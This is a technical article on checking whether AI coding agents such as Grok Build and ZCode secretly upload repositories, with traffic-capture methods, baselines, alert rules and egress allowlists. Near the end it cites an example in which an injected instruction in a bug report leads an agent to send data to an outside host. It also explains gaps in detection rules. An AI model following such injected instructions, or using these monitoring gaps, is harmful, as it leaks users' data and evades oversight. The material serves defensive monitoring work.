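If only the task marker has appeared after several runs, and only in model calls, the developer can report that they found no other marker in this version, with this account, these settings and this task. This doesn't show that the agent never uploads repositories. In Speedscale's capture, for example, the server gave Cursor an address for uploading a zip file of debugging data, but Cursor didn't upload one during the session, so Speedscale never learned what the file would contain.

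Even the narrow statement holds only if the test could have found a marker. The task marker serves as a control. If the agent read `src/price.py` and its marker isn't in the log, the capture is missing something, and the absence of the other two markers isn't evidence that they weren't sent. The developer also has to account for failed handshakes, connections outside the proxy and bodies they couldn't decode. The total size of this unread traffic limits how much data it could contain, but even a few kilobytes could include a password.

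A negative result for one channel doesn't carry over to another. In one of cereblab's control runs, an unread file didn't appear in the model calls. As cereblab noted, this didn't rule out unread files in the separate repository upload, and later runs showed that the upload did contain them.

A client could in principle behave differently when it detects a proxy. Running the same task without the proxy and comparing destinations and bytes sent would reveal any large difference.

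A positive result needs less qualification. A marker in a request shows that the client sent the text, and a status of 200 normally means that the server accepted the request. But neither shows how long the vendor keeps the data or whether it trains models on it.

### When source code or logs are the better check

Traffic tests only cover the conditions that the developer tries. Published source code is better for finding out which conditions trigger an upload. In Codex's client, for example, a developer can look for the code that creates archives or sends files, see which setting controls it, and design a run that should trigger it. The run is still worth doing because the installed program may differ from the published version, and the source doesn't contain values that the server sends later. For closed software, readable text inside the program can serve as a rough substitute for source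 code. In Grok Build, this text included the name of the storage bucket, but such text only shows what a program might do.

Logs are better evidence for anything that happened before the capture began. Another Grok Build user searched the client's local log and found 339 queued repository uploads from earlier use, including one from a session that covered a whole home directory. Some queued uploads may not have finished. Only the vendor's records, or an independent audit of them, can be used to check which uploads arrived and how the data was stored, accessed and deleted. Those records are also the only way to check the model calls of an agent that runs in the cloud.

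## Two repository uploads worked through: Grok Build and ZCode

Between July and September 2026, two developers found coding agents that packed whole Git repositories for upload to cloud storage. cereblab discovered this in Grok Build by decrypting its traffic, and ferstar discovered it in ZCode by examining files on his own disk (*Inside ZCode*, 2026). Someone with only network metadata would have seen part of this, but could also have concluded that no upload took place, as cereblab did at first.

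### The Grok Build captures

Grok Build is a command-line coding agent from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In July 2026, cereblab ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac with a consumer login and read the agent's requests with mitmproxy.

The largest test used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never opened. The client made five model calls totaling 196,705 bytes. It also sent 73 storage requests of about 75 MB each, totaling 5.10 GiB (5.48 GB), and the server accepted all of them. cereblab stopped the capture while the client was still uploading, so the log doesn't show whether it would have uploaded all 12 GB.

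The upload didn't depend on the model doing any work. The account reached its usage limit during the session, and the server refused four model calls. Of the 83 storage requests in the log, 76 succeeded after the first refusal.

cereblab couldn't unpack the 75 MB chunks to see which files they held, so the content had to come from the run in which the agent only had to reply "OK". That run used a real repository with a canary in one file, and the client uploaded a git bundle of 152,102 bytes. Cloning the bundle recovered the canary, along with 47 files and four commits of history. An unrelated repository produced a bundle of 31,743 bytes, which contained its own unread canary.

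Files that the agent read left the machine by two routes. When the agent opened a `.env` file of fake passwords, the client sent the text to the model unredacted in a 48,070-byte request. The client also put the text in a session archive of about 16 KB and uploaded it to storage.

Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not affect the repository upload. The setting controls whether xAI may train on the data, not whether the client sends it.

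### What a monitor would have shown

In the 12 GB session, the model calls and the storage requests both went to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, so the host name would not have distinguished them. Only the encrypted path differed (`/v1/responses` for the model, `/v1/storage` for the upload). A monitor would have shown a coding agent connected to its vendor, but not that xAI's server passed the data on to a Google Cloud bucket, `grok-code-session-traces`. cereblab learned the bucket's name from text in the program and from a file that the client had prepared for upload.

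But context replay can't explain the 5.48 GB of traffic in the 12 GB session. If the first request were 80 KB and each later request were 10 KB larger than the one before, reaching that total would take about 1,040 calls in one unbroken conversation. The last request alone would exceed 10 MB, about 170 times the largest model call in the session.

The chunks were also nearly identical in size, between 75,014,811 and 75,014,871 bytes. If the client sent them one at a time, a packet capture would show nearly equal bursts with short confirmations between them, and no streamed replies. An observer could safely report that the workstation sent xAI more than 5 GB that wasn't model calls, but couldn't tell from the traffic alone whether the data was a repository or something else, such as video files.

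A developer could have gone further without decrypting anything, by changing the size of the repository and watching the upload. cereblab ran such a series with random files and a fresh session each time:

| Repository | What the client sent | Log kept |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of 50.5 MB | No |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of requests of about 7.5 MB | No |
| About 3 GB | 50 MB parts, directly to Google | No |
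| About 12 GB | 75 MB requests, 5.48 GB before the capture stopped | Yes |

If the agent reads nothing and the upload still grows with the repository, the upload's content is by far most likely the repository. But three of the four rows rely on what cereblab saw live. The 64 MB row is also odd, because random data shouldn't shrink to 50.5 MB, so the upload may have left something out.

In the 3 GB row, the client sent xAI's server a request to start the upload, then sent the parts to a different destination, Google's shared host `storage.googleapis.com`. A monitor would have listed xAI and Google separately, with most of the bytes under Google.

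Traffic volume would not have revealed the uploads of the two real repositories. The table compares their bundles with the largest model call in the 12 GB session. It assumes 1,400 bytes of data per packet and a router that samples 1 packet in 1,000.

| Transfer | Bytes | Packets | Chance that the router records none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle of the smaller repository | 31,743 | 23 | 98% |
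| Largest model call | 60,394 | 44 | 96% |
| Bundle of the larger repository | 152,102 | 109 | 90% |
| One chunk of the 12 GB repository | About 75,015,000 | About 53,600 | Practically zero |

The smaller bundle is about half the size of that model call. The five model calls in the 12 GB session totaled 197 KB, an average of 39 KB each. At that average, a single "OK" exchange plus the bundle would come to about 71 KB for the smaller repository and 191 KB for the larger one. In C# Corner's tutorial, Claude Code sends 80 KB for a one-sentence question, with no side upload. Totals this small are unlikely to prompt an investigation of an agent.

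Mapping the destinations would not have helped either. Model calls and storage requests went to the same host, so they would have appeared at the same point on the map. For the direct transfers, Google usually accepts connections at a site near the user, so the mapped location is weak evidence of where the bucket is.

### The reading that cereblab withdrew

cereblab initially concluded that the multi-gigabyte uploads failed and that the client then deleted them from the disk. The evidence came from `nettop`, which showed less than 1 MB for the process under observation. That number may well have been correct. The mistake was to take one process for the whole agent.

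Grok Build used a separate process to coordinate uploads, so those bytes appeared under another process number. Some transfers also went straight to Google without passing through xAI's API host. For these, the client used presigned addresses, which contain temporary permission to write to a bucket. A filter on xAI's API host would have caught the 12 GB session but missed the 3 GB one.

The total for the whole network interface would have included both. That total also counts backups and video calls, but several gigabytes of upload during a session with a handful of model calls would be hard to overlook. A per-process figure is therefore worth comparing with the interface total before reporting that nothing left the machine.

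cereblab retracted an inference from the disk too. The client keeps files waiting for upload in `~/.grok/upload_queue`, and an earlier draft took the emptying of that folder as a sign that the uploads had worked. The folder empties whether the client sends the files or gives up on them. The final analysis relies on decrypted requests that the server accepted.

### What the captures left open

cereblab did not prove that xAI trained its models on the uploaded code. The captures establish that the client sent the data and that xAI's server accepted it. cereblab also found no description of the upload in the install script or the quickstart guide, but didn't search all of xAI's documentation, so the company may have disclosed it somewhere else.

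It is unclear whether Grok Build also uploaded files that git ignores. The Hacker News states that an ignored file that had never been committed stayed out of the bundle, which follows from git bundles containing only committed material. But text in the program also refers to an archive, `after_codebase.tar.gz`, which might include uncommitted files. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys, a password database and photos, which few people commit to git. cereblab didn't test an ignored file, and the user's report is a single account without a published traffic capture.

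Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, writes that Grok Build uploaded every file it could find in the folder and sent secrets unencrypted. But cereblab recovered only tracked files and their history. The secrets, though unredacted, were encrypted in transit with TLS, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network could not have read them.

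cereblab also captured other agents' traffic. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before it finished a realistic task, so its result says much less. For Claude Code and Codex, these captures are better evidence than Arize's comparison of the vendors' documentation, though only for the conditions that cereblab tried.

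### How the uploads stopped

On 13 July, the same version 0.2.93 stopped making storage requests. The Hacker News reports that cereblab repeated the test six times and saw no uploads. The server's settings now included `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and another developer, Peter Dedene, reported the same value for his account.

A network monitor would have shown the same program still contacting the same host but sending less data. An employer who first tested Grok Build on 14 July could have found no repository upload and wrongly assumed there had been none the week before.

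xAI responded on the social network X rather than in a security notice. It stated that it never stores code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, and that other users could run the command `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete earlier data. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded so far. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company added that it had turned off default retention for all users from 12 July. It published the client's source code on 15 July.

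Most of these measures concern what xAI keeps. cereblab tested the `/privacy` command and found that it didn't block what the client sent. xAI also said it had respected the choice of users who disabled data upload. This may be true for users who changed a setting in the client's configuration file, since a commenter on cereblab's page found that this setting blocked the repository upload. It was not true for users who turned off "Improve the model", the setting a worried user would probably have tried.

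xAI did not explain why it collected full repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many users it affected, according to The Hacker News. Musk wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely replies that git history and password files have no debugging value, though he too suspects that engineers only wanted to make debugging easier. The names in the program fit either view. The bucket's name refers to session traces, which are a debugging tool, but the code that fills it belongs to a component named `xai-data-collector`.

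The published source code partly shows whether the uploads could resume. Willison found that it still contained code for uploading to a Google bucket, but that the function that uploaded session archives now returned a fixed error. An analysis of the installed version 0.2.99, cited by The Hacker News, found the upload code intact and disabled only by a server setting.

### ZCode's archive

ZCode is a desktop coding app from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. In September 2026, the user ferstar was clearing disk space and noticed that the app's data folder had grown past 700 MB. The folder contained an encrypted archive of 313,070,842 bytes and a small readable file that recorded the archive's status. The status file identified one of his commercial projects, gave the size of the data before packing as 345,549,173 bytes, and listed 564 failures.

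He then read the client's program code to find out where the archive was supposed to go. It uploads a snapshot in four steps:

1. The client asks `zcode.z.ai` for permission. The reply contains a temporary credential for Alibaba Cloud's storage service, a maximum size and a public key.
2. The client packs the workspace into a compressed archive and encrypts it with a new random key.
3. It encrypts that random key with the public key from step 1, so only someone with the matching private key can open the archive.
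4. It sends the archive directly to Alibaba's storage, which notifies Z.ai when the upload is complete.

The app had open connections to `zcode.z.ai` and two Alibaba storage servers, which fitted this account. ferstar tried every private key on his computer, and none opened the archive. An interception proxy would have shown only the same ciphertext.

However, the client had left a readable list of the files, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*. The snapshot held 42,411 files. Git's folder made up 86.6% of the data, including 196.1 MB of large files in Git's cache and 102.2 MB of Git objects with the full commit history.

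Nobody outside Z.ai could open the archive, but the sizes allow a rough check of this list. Git's objects are already compressed, and large binary files often are too, so the 86.6% they make up, about 299 MB, should hardly shrink. This leaves about 14 MB of the archive for the remaining 46 MB of source code and documents. Source code commonly compresses to around 30% of its size, so the archive's size is roughly consistent with the list.

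DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, reports more of ferstar's findings. The client took snapshots before each prompt and when a task ended, up to 62 times in one session. After he deleted the archive waiting to be uploaded, the client packed a new one within half an hour. The interface had two switches, but neither stopped the packing or the upload. One controlled only whether data was used for training, and the other only whether the server indexed the snapshots it had received.

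One snapshot did reach Z.ai. Stan reports that it was about 15 KB and came from a public repository of 538 files. That is about 28 bytes per file, too little for ordinary source files even after compression. The status file labels the 313 MB archive a "baseline", which suggests that the client also made smaller snapshots of recent changes. The uploaded snapshot may have been one of these.

ferstar's own evidence is therefore uneven. He shows convincingly that ZCode packed a private project with its history and kept trying to upload it. The upload that he saw succeed was small and contained public code. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, adds that another blogger, Feng Ruohang, reported at least three uploads. Z.ai's admission that the feature could upload repository data, and had affected some users, matters more than either report.

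### What 564 failures do to a byte count

The failure count sets a limit on how much of this archive's data ZCode can have sent. If every attempt had transferred the whole archive before failing, the workstation would have sent:

**564 × 313,070,842 bytes ≈ 177 GB**

At an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s, that would keep the connection busy for nearly 20 hours and still leave no copy of the archive in Z.ai's bucket.

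This is an upper limit. The client requests permission before it sends anything, and the reply includes a maximum size, so the client could have stopped there if the archive was too large. At, say, 5 KB of traffic per request, 564 attempts would have sent less than 3 MB. The count of failures doesn't show how far each attempt got, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. A router's flow records for the period could have narrowed the range.

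The status file shows only that no upload attempt succeeded. Parts of the archive, or all of it, may have crossed the network many times, so the file doesn't support Stan's claim that the archive never left ferstar's machine. Headlines have made the opposite error by treating the 313 MB as a completed upload.

A monitor that ranked transfers by volume could have put these failures at the top of its list and the successful 15 KB upload at the bottom. The 15 KB file would fill about 11 packets, far fewer than one model call. The destination would have been a better clue than the volume for ZCode, because it used a separate storage host just for the upload. Alibaba's storage service normally puts the bucket's name and region in the host name, so the SNI for Z.ai's bucket `zcode-prod` would look like `zcode-prod.oss-<region>.aliyuncs.com`. A developer who noticed that name could reasonably ask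 why a coding agent was writing to a storage bucket, however few bytes it sent.

### Storage outside China

The Indian Express reports that users accused ZCode of uploading their repositories to "overseas cloud servers". The claim that the servers were overseas has less support than the rest. ferstar's check of open connections shows that the storage belonged to Alibaba, but Alibaba runs data centres inside and outside China. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reports that companies asked Z.ai whether the data had crossed a border or been stored abroad, so at least some of its customers considered the question open. The region in the storage host name would be good initial evidence of where the data was stored.

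If the bucket was in Singapore, its location would matter to a company in Shanghai, because the company's code would have left the country without its knowledge. But the location would not show who could read the code. Alibaba stored the archive but had no key to it, while Z.ai had the key and could open the archive from anywhere. For confidentiality, who holds the private key therefore matters more than where the bucket is.

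A developer in Berlin who worried about the Chinese government could make the opposite mistake and be reassured by a map showing traffic to Singapore, although a company in Beijing held the only key.

Several of the legal objections don't depend on the bucket's location and would also apply to one in Hangzhou. DoNews points out that China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to tell people clearly what they collect and why, and to collect only what that purpose requires. Z.ai's privacy policy mentioned text, files and code that users submit in a conversation, but not snapshots of entire repositories. DoNews also argues that an employee who accepts a consumer privacy policy has no authority to give away the employer's source code.

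### Z.ai's explanation and the outside checks

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar published. It traced the uploads to ZCode's code indexing feature, which supports restoring checkpoints, returning to older versions and generating a Repo Wiki, a set of pages that describe a codebase. The company said that generating these pages in the cloud could trigger an upload, and that the feature had been on by default after its launch. It also said it destroyed the data as soon as the pages were ready.

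The Repo Wiki would explain the encryption. If Z.ai's servers write the pages, they need the private key to read the code. Restoring checkpoints is a weaker explanation, because the client couldn't open its own archive. ferstar argues that a backup made for the user would have a key on the user's machine, and that the only purpose of a key held solely by the server is to let the server read the code. This supports the claim that Z.ai could read the code, but it doesn't establish that anyone there opened an archive or that the purpose was anything other than the Wiki.

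The explanation also doesn't account for the Git history. DoNews notes that Z.ai now states in its documentation that the feature doesn't read Git's folder, but that folder made up most of ferstar's archive. Z.ai also didn't say in its first reply which actions triggered a snapshot. Stan observes that the statement describes a feature that worked as designed, even though Z.ai presented the change as a fix.

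On 21 September, Z.ai released ZCode 3.14.0 without the Repo Wiki or the snapshot upload, and published the source code. *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which includes the results of two outside checks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, found no data in the `zcode-prod` bucket. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the bucket and its contents, and found no function in the new client that could trigger a snapshot. Z.ai also says in the statement that it kept no code and never trained on it.

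The inspectors could check what no user could, and their findings are better evidence than the company's word alone. But the empty bucket shows only that it held nothing when they looked. It doesn't show how many repositories had been there, whether someone had copied them elsewhere or who had opened them. Access logs might, if Z.ai kept any. Three days later, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that the full audit reports and any record of past access or decryption were still undisclosed. On 28 September, Z.ai again announced that it had removed the upload path and deleted the data, this time with version 3.14.3 and free credits for users, according to IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token*.

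ferstar confirmed that the upload code had gone from the published version. He also found that the repository contained only two commits, Stan reports, so it doesn't show when the upload code arrived or how it changed. xAI had published Grok Build's code in a single commit, with the same result. Outsiders can inspect what both clients do now, but can't use either repository to reconstruct which users the earlier versions affected.

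Z.ai also announced zero data retention for its model service. According to Lianhe Zaobao, it covers the prompts and answers of model calls, and customers have to apply for it. The company may still keep data for 30 days or longer for file storage products or to meet legal requirements. The policy would not have prevented the snapshots, which were uploaded separately from the model calls.

On 18 September, the company Chengming Technology claimed that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including complete source code, database passwords and employees' personal information. Three days later it withdrew the claim and said that it had "wrong evidence", The Indian Express reports. The company did not respond to questions, so the nature of the error is unknown. The retraction removes one reported case of harm but does not affect the evidence in ferstar's files or Z.ai's own admission. A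 company that suspects such an upload would need to know which snapshots had succeeded and what they contained. Without help from Z.ai, it could learn this only from the local status files and file lists.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

Disk use was a warning sign in both cases. ferstar found his archive during a cleanup, and cereblab notes that Grok Build's upload queue could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk. The first three rows of the table list what a network monitor could have shown, and the remaining rows list what required other evidence.

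| Evidence | Grok Build | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | xAI's API host, the same as for model calls; Google's shared storage host in the 3 GB test | `zcode.z.ai`, then Alibaba's storage, probably with the bucket's name in the SNI |
| Volume | An upload of more than 5 GB that model calls can't explain; nothing unusual for bundles of 32 and 152 KB | Between a few megabytes and 177 GB for 564 failures; nothing unusual for the 15 KB upload that succeeded |
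| Geography | At most the place where the connection ended, not the bucket's location | Possibly the bucket's region; not who held the key |
| Decrypted requests | The unread canary, the Git history, the unredacted passwords and the server's acceptance | The permission request to `zcode.z.ai`; the archive itself would stay unreadable |
| Local files and program code | The bucket's name and the separate upload component | The project, the file list, the failure count, the encryption method and the switches that had no effect |
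| The company's records | Retention, use and deletion | Which snapshots Z.ai opened, how many users it affected, and deletion |

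## Setting a baseline and judging an alert

To catch an upload like Grok Build's or ZCode's with its network monitor, a company needs a record of what each agent normally sends (a baseline) and rules for deciding which departures from it to investigate.

### Recording the baseline

An agent's traffic depends on what it is doing, so a baseline takes four kinds of session:

1. Start-up: capture from the moment the agent opens until it is ready for a prompt. This covers login, update checks and the download of settings.
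2. Idle: leave the agent open in a project for an hour without giving it a prompt.
3. Small task: have it fix a known bug, which might take ten model calls.
4. Long task: give it work that takes forty calls or more, ideally enough to trigger compaction.

The test project should be much larger than the traffic of an ordinary session. An upload of an entire repository that packs down to 200 MB will stand out, but an upload of a 1 MB repository could go unnoticed among the model calls.

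For each session, the developer records the agent's version, the account type, the settings and the date. For each destination, the developer also records the number of bytes sent, their purpose and the program that sent them. If traffic for two purposes goes to the same host, decrypting one session can show how many bytes serve each purpose. The table gives an invented example of an agent that resends its full conversation with every call. Its first request is 80 KB, and each later request is 10 KB larger than the one before.

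| Purpose (each on its own host) | Start-up | Idle, one hour | Small task | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 0 | 0 | 1.25 MB | 11 MB |
| Login and settings | 30 KB | 5 KB | 5 KB | 10 KB |
| Telemetry | 20 KB | 40 KB | 60 KB | 300 KB |
| `git push`, run by the agent | 0 | 0 | 50 KB | 400 KB |
| Cloud storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are the most useful entries in a baseline, because if an agent has never sent anything to cloud storage, even a small upload there is a change.

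For the other rows, setting the threshold at the highest baseline value produces many false alerts. If ordinary sessions are alike, the chance that a new one exceeds the highest of *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 baseline sessions, that is 5%, so a company whose developers start 300 sessions a day would get about 15 false alerts a day for each row. Reducing that to one a day would take 299 baseline sessions or a threshold well above the highest value. Real projects vary more than test tasks, so there would probably be more false alerts than this.

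The developer should repeat the baseline after every update. They should also repeat it on a schedule, because a server can change what an unchanged client uploads, as happened with Grok Build. One idle session and one small task per week take little work. Both tests should use the same type of account as the company's developers, because a vendor can turn a feature on for only some accounts.

### Five signals, strongest first

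Each of these signals can have an innocent cause, so the table also gives a first check.

| Signal | Common innocent causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or a program it started, contacts a new destination | A web page it fetched, a package registry, a new MCP server, a vendor's new host | The program and the bytes sent |
| A large upload goes to storage rather than to the model's host | A `git push` with large files, package publishing, a container image | The commands running at the time |
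| The agent uploads data while idle | A crash report, delayed telemetry, project indexing | The idle row of the baseline |
| An upload is close to the repository's size | A first push to a new remote, a backup, a container image that includes the source code | The repository's packed size, with and without history |
| A connection goes to an unexpected country | A moved edge server, a VPN, a database error | A ping from the same workstation |

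A new destination comes first because it can reveal a transfer of any size and gives the investigator a name to look up, but it is also a noisy signal. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, a ready-made rule for Macs, raises an alert when an AI tool contacts an unfamiliar domain. Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium and says it treats a domain as new if no matching program has contacted it in the past seven days. A service that developers use once a fortnight can therefore raise an alert every time. A leak that repeats daily to the same domain raises only one, because the rule then treats that domain as familiar.

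The rule also has two gaps. First, it matches programs such as `claude`, `codex`, `cursor` and `npx` but not `git`, `curl` or `python`, so it misses many of the connections that an agent's shell commands open. It would also miss ZCode entirely unless someone added the program's name. Second, it exempts `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.cloudflarestorage.com` because ordinary software uses these hosts constantly, but the exemption also covers storage buckets, including the Google host that received some of Grok Build's uploads.

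A company can fill these gaps by including the agent's child processes and handling storage hosts separately. Some uploads to storage are documented features. Cursor's *Security & Network* states that its cloud agents upload screenshots, videos and log references to `cloud-agent-artifacts.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, and that workers on a customer's own machines use the same host, so the baseline should include that exact hostname.

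An upload while the agent is idle is suspicious because no task explains it, but clients often queue telemetry and crash reports and send them later. Size helps distinguish these delayed reports from suspicious uploads, since a 200 KB crash report is ordinary but a 50 MB upload with no prompt is unusual.

A match between an upload's size and the repository's size is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company sees 20 large uploads a day, all between 1 and 100 MB, and an upload is as likely to be between 1 and 10 MB as between 10 and 100 MB. An unrelated upload then has a 4.4% chance of falling within 10% of the size of a typical repository in that range, which means nearly one accidental match a day. A tolerance of 1% reduces this to about one every twelve days.

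The country comes last because geolocation databases are often wrong about servers and a correct location says little about who receives the data.

A single connection can trigger several signals, so alerts about the same connection aren't independent pieces of evidence. An upload to a new bucket in Singapore would trigger the first, second and fifth signals, as would a push to a container registry there.

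### Choosing a threshold

A company that wants an alert whenever an agent uploads 10 MB has to decide whether to measure each connection separately or add up everything sent to a destination, and over what period.

| What leaves the workstation | 10 MB in one connection | 10 MB to one destination in an hour | 10 MB to one destination in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50 MB archive, sent whole | Alert | Alert | Alert |
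| The same archive in 7.5 MB chunks on seven connections, within minutes | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| The same chunks, sent 90 minutes apart | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| A repository bundle of 152 KB | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| A 40-byte access key | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| A `git push` with a 30 MB design file | False alert | False alert | False alert |
| Twelve crash reports of 1 MB over a day | No alert | No alert | False alert |

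A longer period catches slower transfers, but it also lets ordinary traffic accumulate until it crosses the threshold. Totals by destination miss the archive if the client sends each chunk to a different host name, so the company should also add up the bytes by program.

The model's host needs its own threshold, because a 40-call session with full replay sends 11 MB there without any file upload. A limit of 50 MB per session would have caught the 5.48 GB that Grok Build sent through its model host, but it would miss the upload of a 30 MB repository.

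No volume threshold catches the access key. A threshold of 100 KB would catch the 152 KB bundle if it went to a separate host, but would also flag many ordinary pushes. Since real leaks are probably rare, most alerts will be false at any of these settings, as with the traffic classifiers.

### Noise on real machines

The security company Sophos examined a week of its endpoint data and found that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules written to catch human intruders, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026). During ordinary work, the agents decrypted browser credentials, listed the contents of Windows' credential store and downloaded files with built-in system tools.

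The Hacker News reports that Sophos recommends narrowing the rules for routine download and scripting alerts by the agent's parent process, its workspace folder or the reputation of the download site. This removes many unnecessary alerts, but an exemption for everything run under `claude.exe` would also cover a command that a malicious web page tricked Claude Code into running. An exemption that requires both the parent process and a known destination is safer.

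Elastic's July 2026 case shows how alerts pile up on a single Mac. On 20 July, the company's software flagged components of VPN programs as malicious. The next day, a Python script contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data rather than send it. On 22 July, alerts spiked for programs that an AI tool had started. The rule behind those alerts fires even for `git status`. The tunnels that Elastic could not explain appeared on 23 July.

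A command that printed Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store also set off a serious-looking alert, but this was documented behaviour. An analyst who had spent three days closing alerts like these could easily have closed the tunnel alerts too.

Elastic treats alerts about an agent's child processes as background until a password, a tunnel or a program that survives a restart appears nearby. It keeps alerts for those three prominent even when a trusted agent is the parent, and it does not recommend turning the noisy rules off. It also advises identifying the type of service before relying on a reputation label. Security tools often flag free tunnel services because attackers use them, but developers also use them to show a colleague a local website. A tunnel can also make a volume alert misleading, because if the colleague downloads a 52 MB file through it, the monitor shows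 a 52 MB upload from the laptop.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a monitor in Berlin reports that a developer's workstation sent 52 MB to a cloud-storage address in Singapore between 14:02 and 14:06. A coding agent was running at the time. The details below are invented, but the steps apply to any alert of this kind.

The first step is to check the volume reported in the alert. The office router counts every packet rather than a sample, and its records show seven connections, six of 7.8 MB and one of 5.2 MB, for a total of 52 MB. About 1 MB came back, roughly what acknowledgements alone would produce, so this was a one-way upload and not a series of model calls. Packet headers add nearly 4%, which leaves about 50.1 MB of data. No connection reached 10 MB, so only a rule that adds up bytes by destination could have raised the alert.

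The next step is to check the name, which is `example-artifacts.s3.ap-southeast-1.amazonaws.com` in both the DNS reply and the SNI. This is a bucket in Amazon's storage service, and `ap-southeast-1` is Amazon's code for Singapore, so the map location was correct in this case. The name doesn't identify the tenant, because the customer who creates a bucket chooses its name.

The workstation's process log shows that the agent's client opened all seven connections. That rules out `git push` and package publishing, which run as separate programs, and container image uploads, which Docker's background service would have sent.

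The analyst then looks for commands that ran at the same time. The agent's transcript may be enough to find them, but companies can also collect records of agent activity centrally. Elastic Security Labs describes using hooks in Cursor to capture every tool call, shell command and file read, and its *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (2026) covers Claude Code's built-in log export. In this case, the records show that the agent changed a web page, ran browser tests that saved video recordings, and committed the result without pushing it.

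No command compressed or split any files. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* flags such commands before network activity as possible preparation for theft. Their absence here is only weak evidence against theft, because a client can compress files inside its own process.

Three commands give the repository's packed size, with and without its history:

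```
git bundle create /tmp/check.bundle --all
git archive --format=tar.gz -o /tmp/check.tar.gz HEAD
ls -l /tmp/check.*
```

The bundle, which contains the full history, is 49.7 MB, and the archive of current files is 11 MB. The folder of test recordings is 47 MB. The bundle is within 1% of the upload. Under the earlier assumptions, an unrelated upload would match one given size that closely about 0.4% of the time, or 1.3% for the three sizes compared here. But a documented feature for uploading recordings is also more common than a hidden repository upload, and 3 MB of logs would make up the difference. Three explanations survive:

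| Explanation | For | Against | Upload expected in the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client uploaded the repository with its history | The size matches within 1% | The baseline for this version shows no such upload | About 5 MB |
| The client uploaded the test recordings | The agent had just made them | They are 6% too small on their own | 47 to 50 MB |
| The client sent a large debugging archive | The client sent it without a command | No crash or error in the logs | Probably neither |

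The best next test for distinguishing between these explanations is to give the agent the same task in a throwaway repository with a 5 MB bundle and the same web page and browser tests. If the upload shrinks to about 5 MB, it probably contains the repository, and if it stays near 50 MB, it probably contains the recordings. Like cereblab's size tests on Grok Build, this test doesn't require decrypting the traffic.

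Before running the test, the analyst should copy the logs, the packet capture and the client's data folder, since the client may empty its upload queue. In the meantime, the company can block the bucket for every machine except the test machine, which must be able to reach it. The analyst should run the test soon, with the same client version and account as in the alert. If the client uploads nothing, the vendor may have switched uploading off, and the original alert remains unexplained.

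### Wording the finding

The evidence available at each stage supports a different statement:

| Confidence | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Network records and the process log | "On 6 October, the agent's client sent about 50 MB from a workstation in Berlin to a storage bucket in Amazon's Singapore region. The content and the owner of the bucket are unknown." |
| Medium | The size comparison, and an upload of about 5 MB in the test | "The agent very probably uploaded the project's Git repository, including its history. The upload matched the repository's packed size, and a smaller repository produced a smaller upload. Nobody has read the content." |
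| High | A canary test with a decrypted upload | "This version of the agent uploads Git repositories with their history. A decrypted test upload contained text from a file that the agent had not opened. The upload on 6 October very probably contained the same kind of data." |

Even in the third statement, the original upload is only very probable, because the analyst read a later upload. None of the statements is about theft or training. "Leaked" and "stole" are claims about who received the data and why, and the evidence so far doesn't show either.

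If the test had again produced an upload of nearly 50 MB, the medium-confidence statement would be about the recordings instead. The recordings might still be a problem if they showed customer data.

### Blocking unknown destinations

A monitor reports the 52 MB only after it has been sent, but an egress allowlist, which lets a program connect only to approved hosts, can stop an upload before it starts. It also works for transfers that are too small for any volume rule. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a bug report includes an instruction to run a command that sends the latest commit message to `httpbin.org`, and the agent follows it. An allowlist without `httpbin.org` would block the connection.

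Most coding agents now have such a control, but the traffic it covers differs between agents. The table is based on the vendors' documentation: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, GitHub's for Copilot, and Docker's *Local policy*, which covers sandboxes that a whole agent can run inside.

| Control | Traffic it covers | Default state | Unlisted host |
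|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Off | Asks the user in most cases, or refuses under a strict setting |
| Codex's sandbox and network proxy | Commands and the programs they start | Network off for commands; the proxy with domain rules is also off | Blocks it if the proxy is on |
| Cursor's local sandbox | Commands inside the sandbox | Network blocked | Blocks it |
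| Firewall for Copilot's cloud agent | Programs started through its shell tool | On, with a list of common package hosts | Blocks it and adds a warning to the pull request |
| Docker's sandboxes | All TCP traffic from the sandbox | The user chooses a preset | Blocks it and asks for approval, unless the preset is "Open" |

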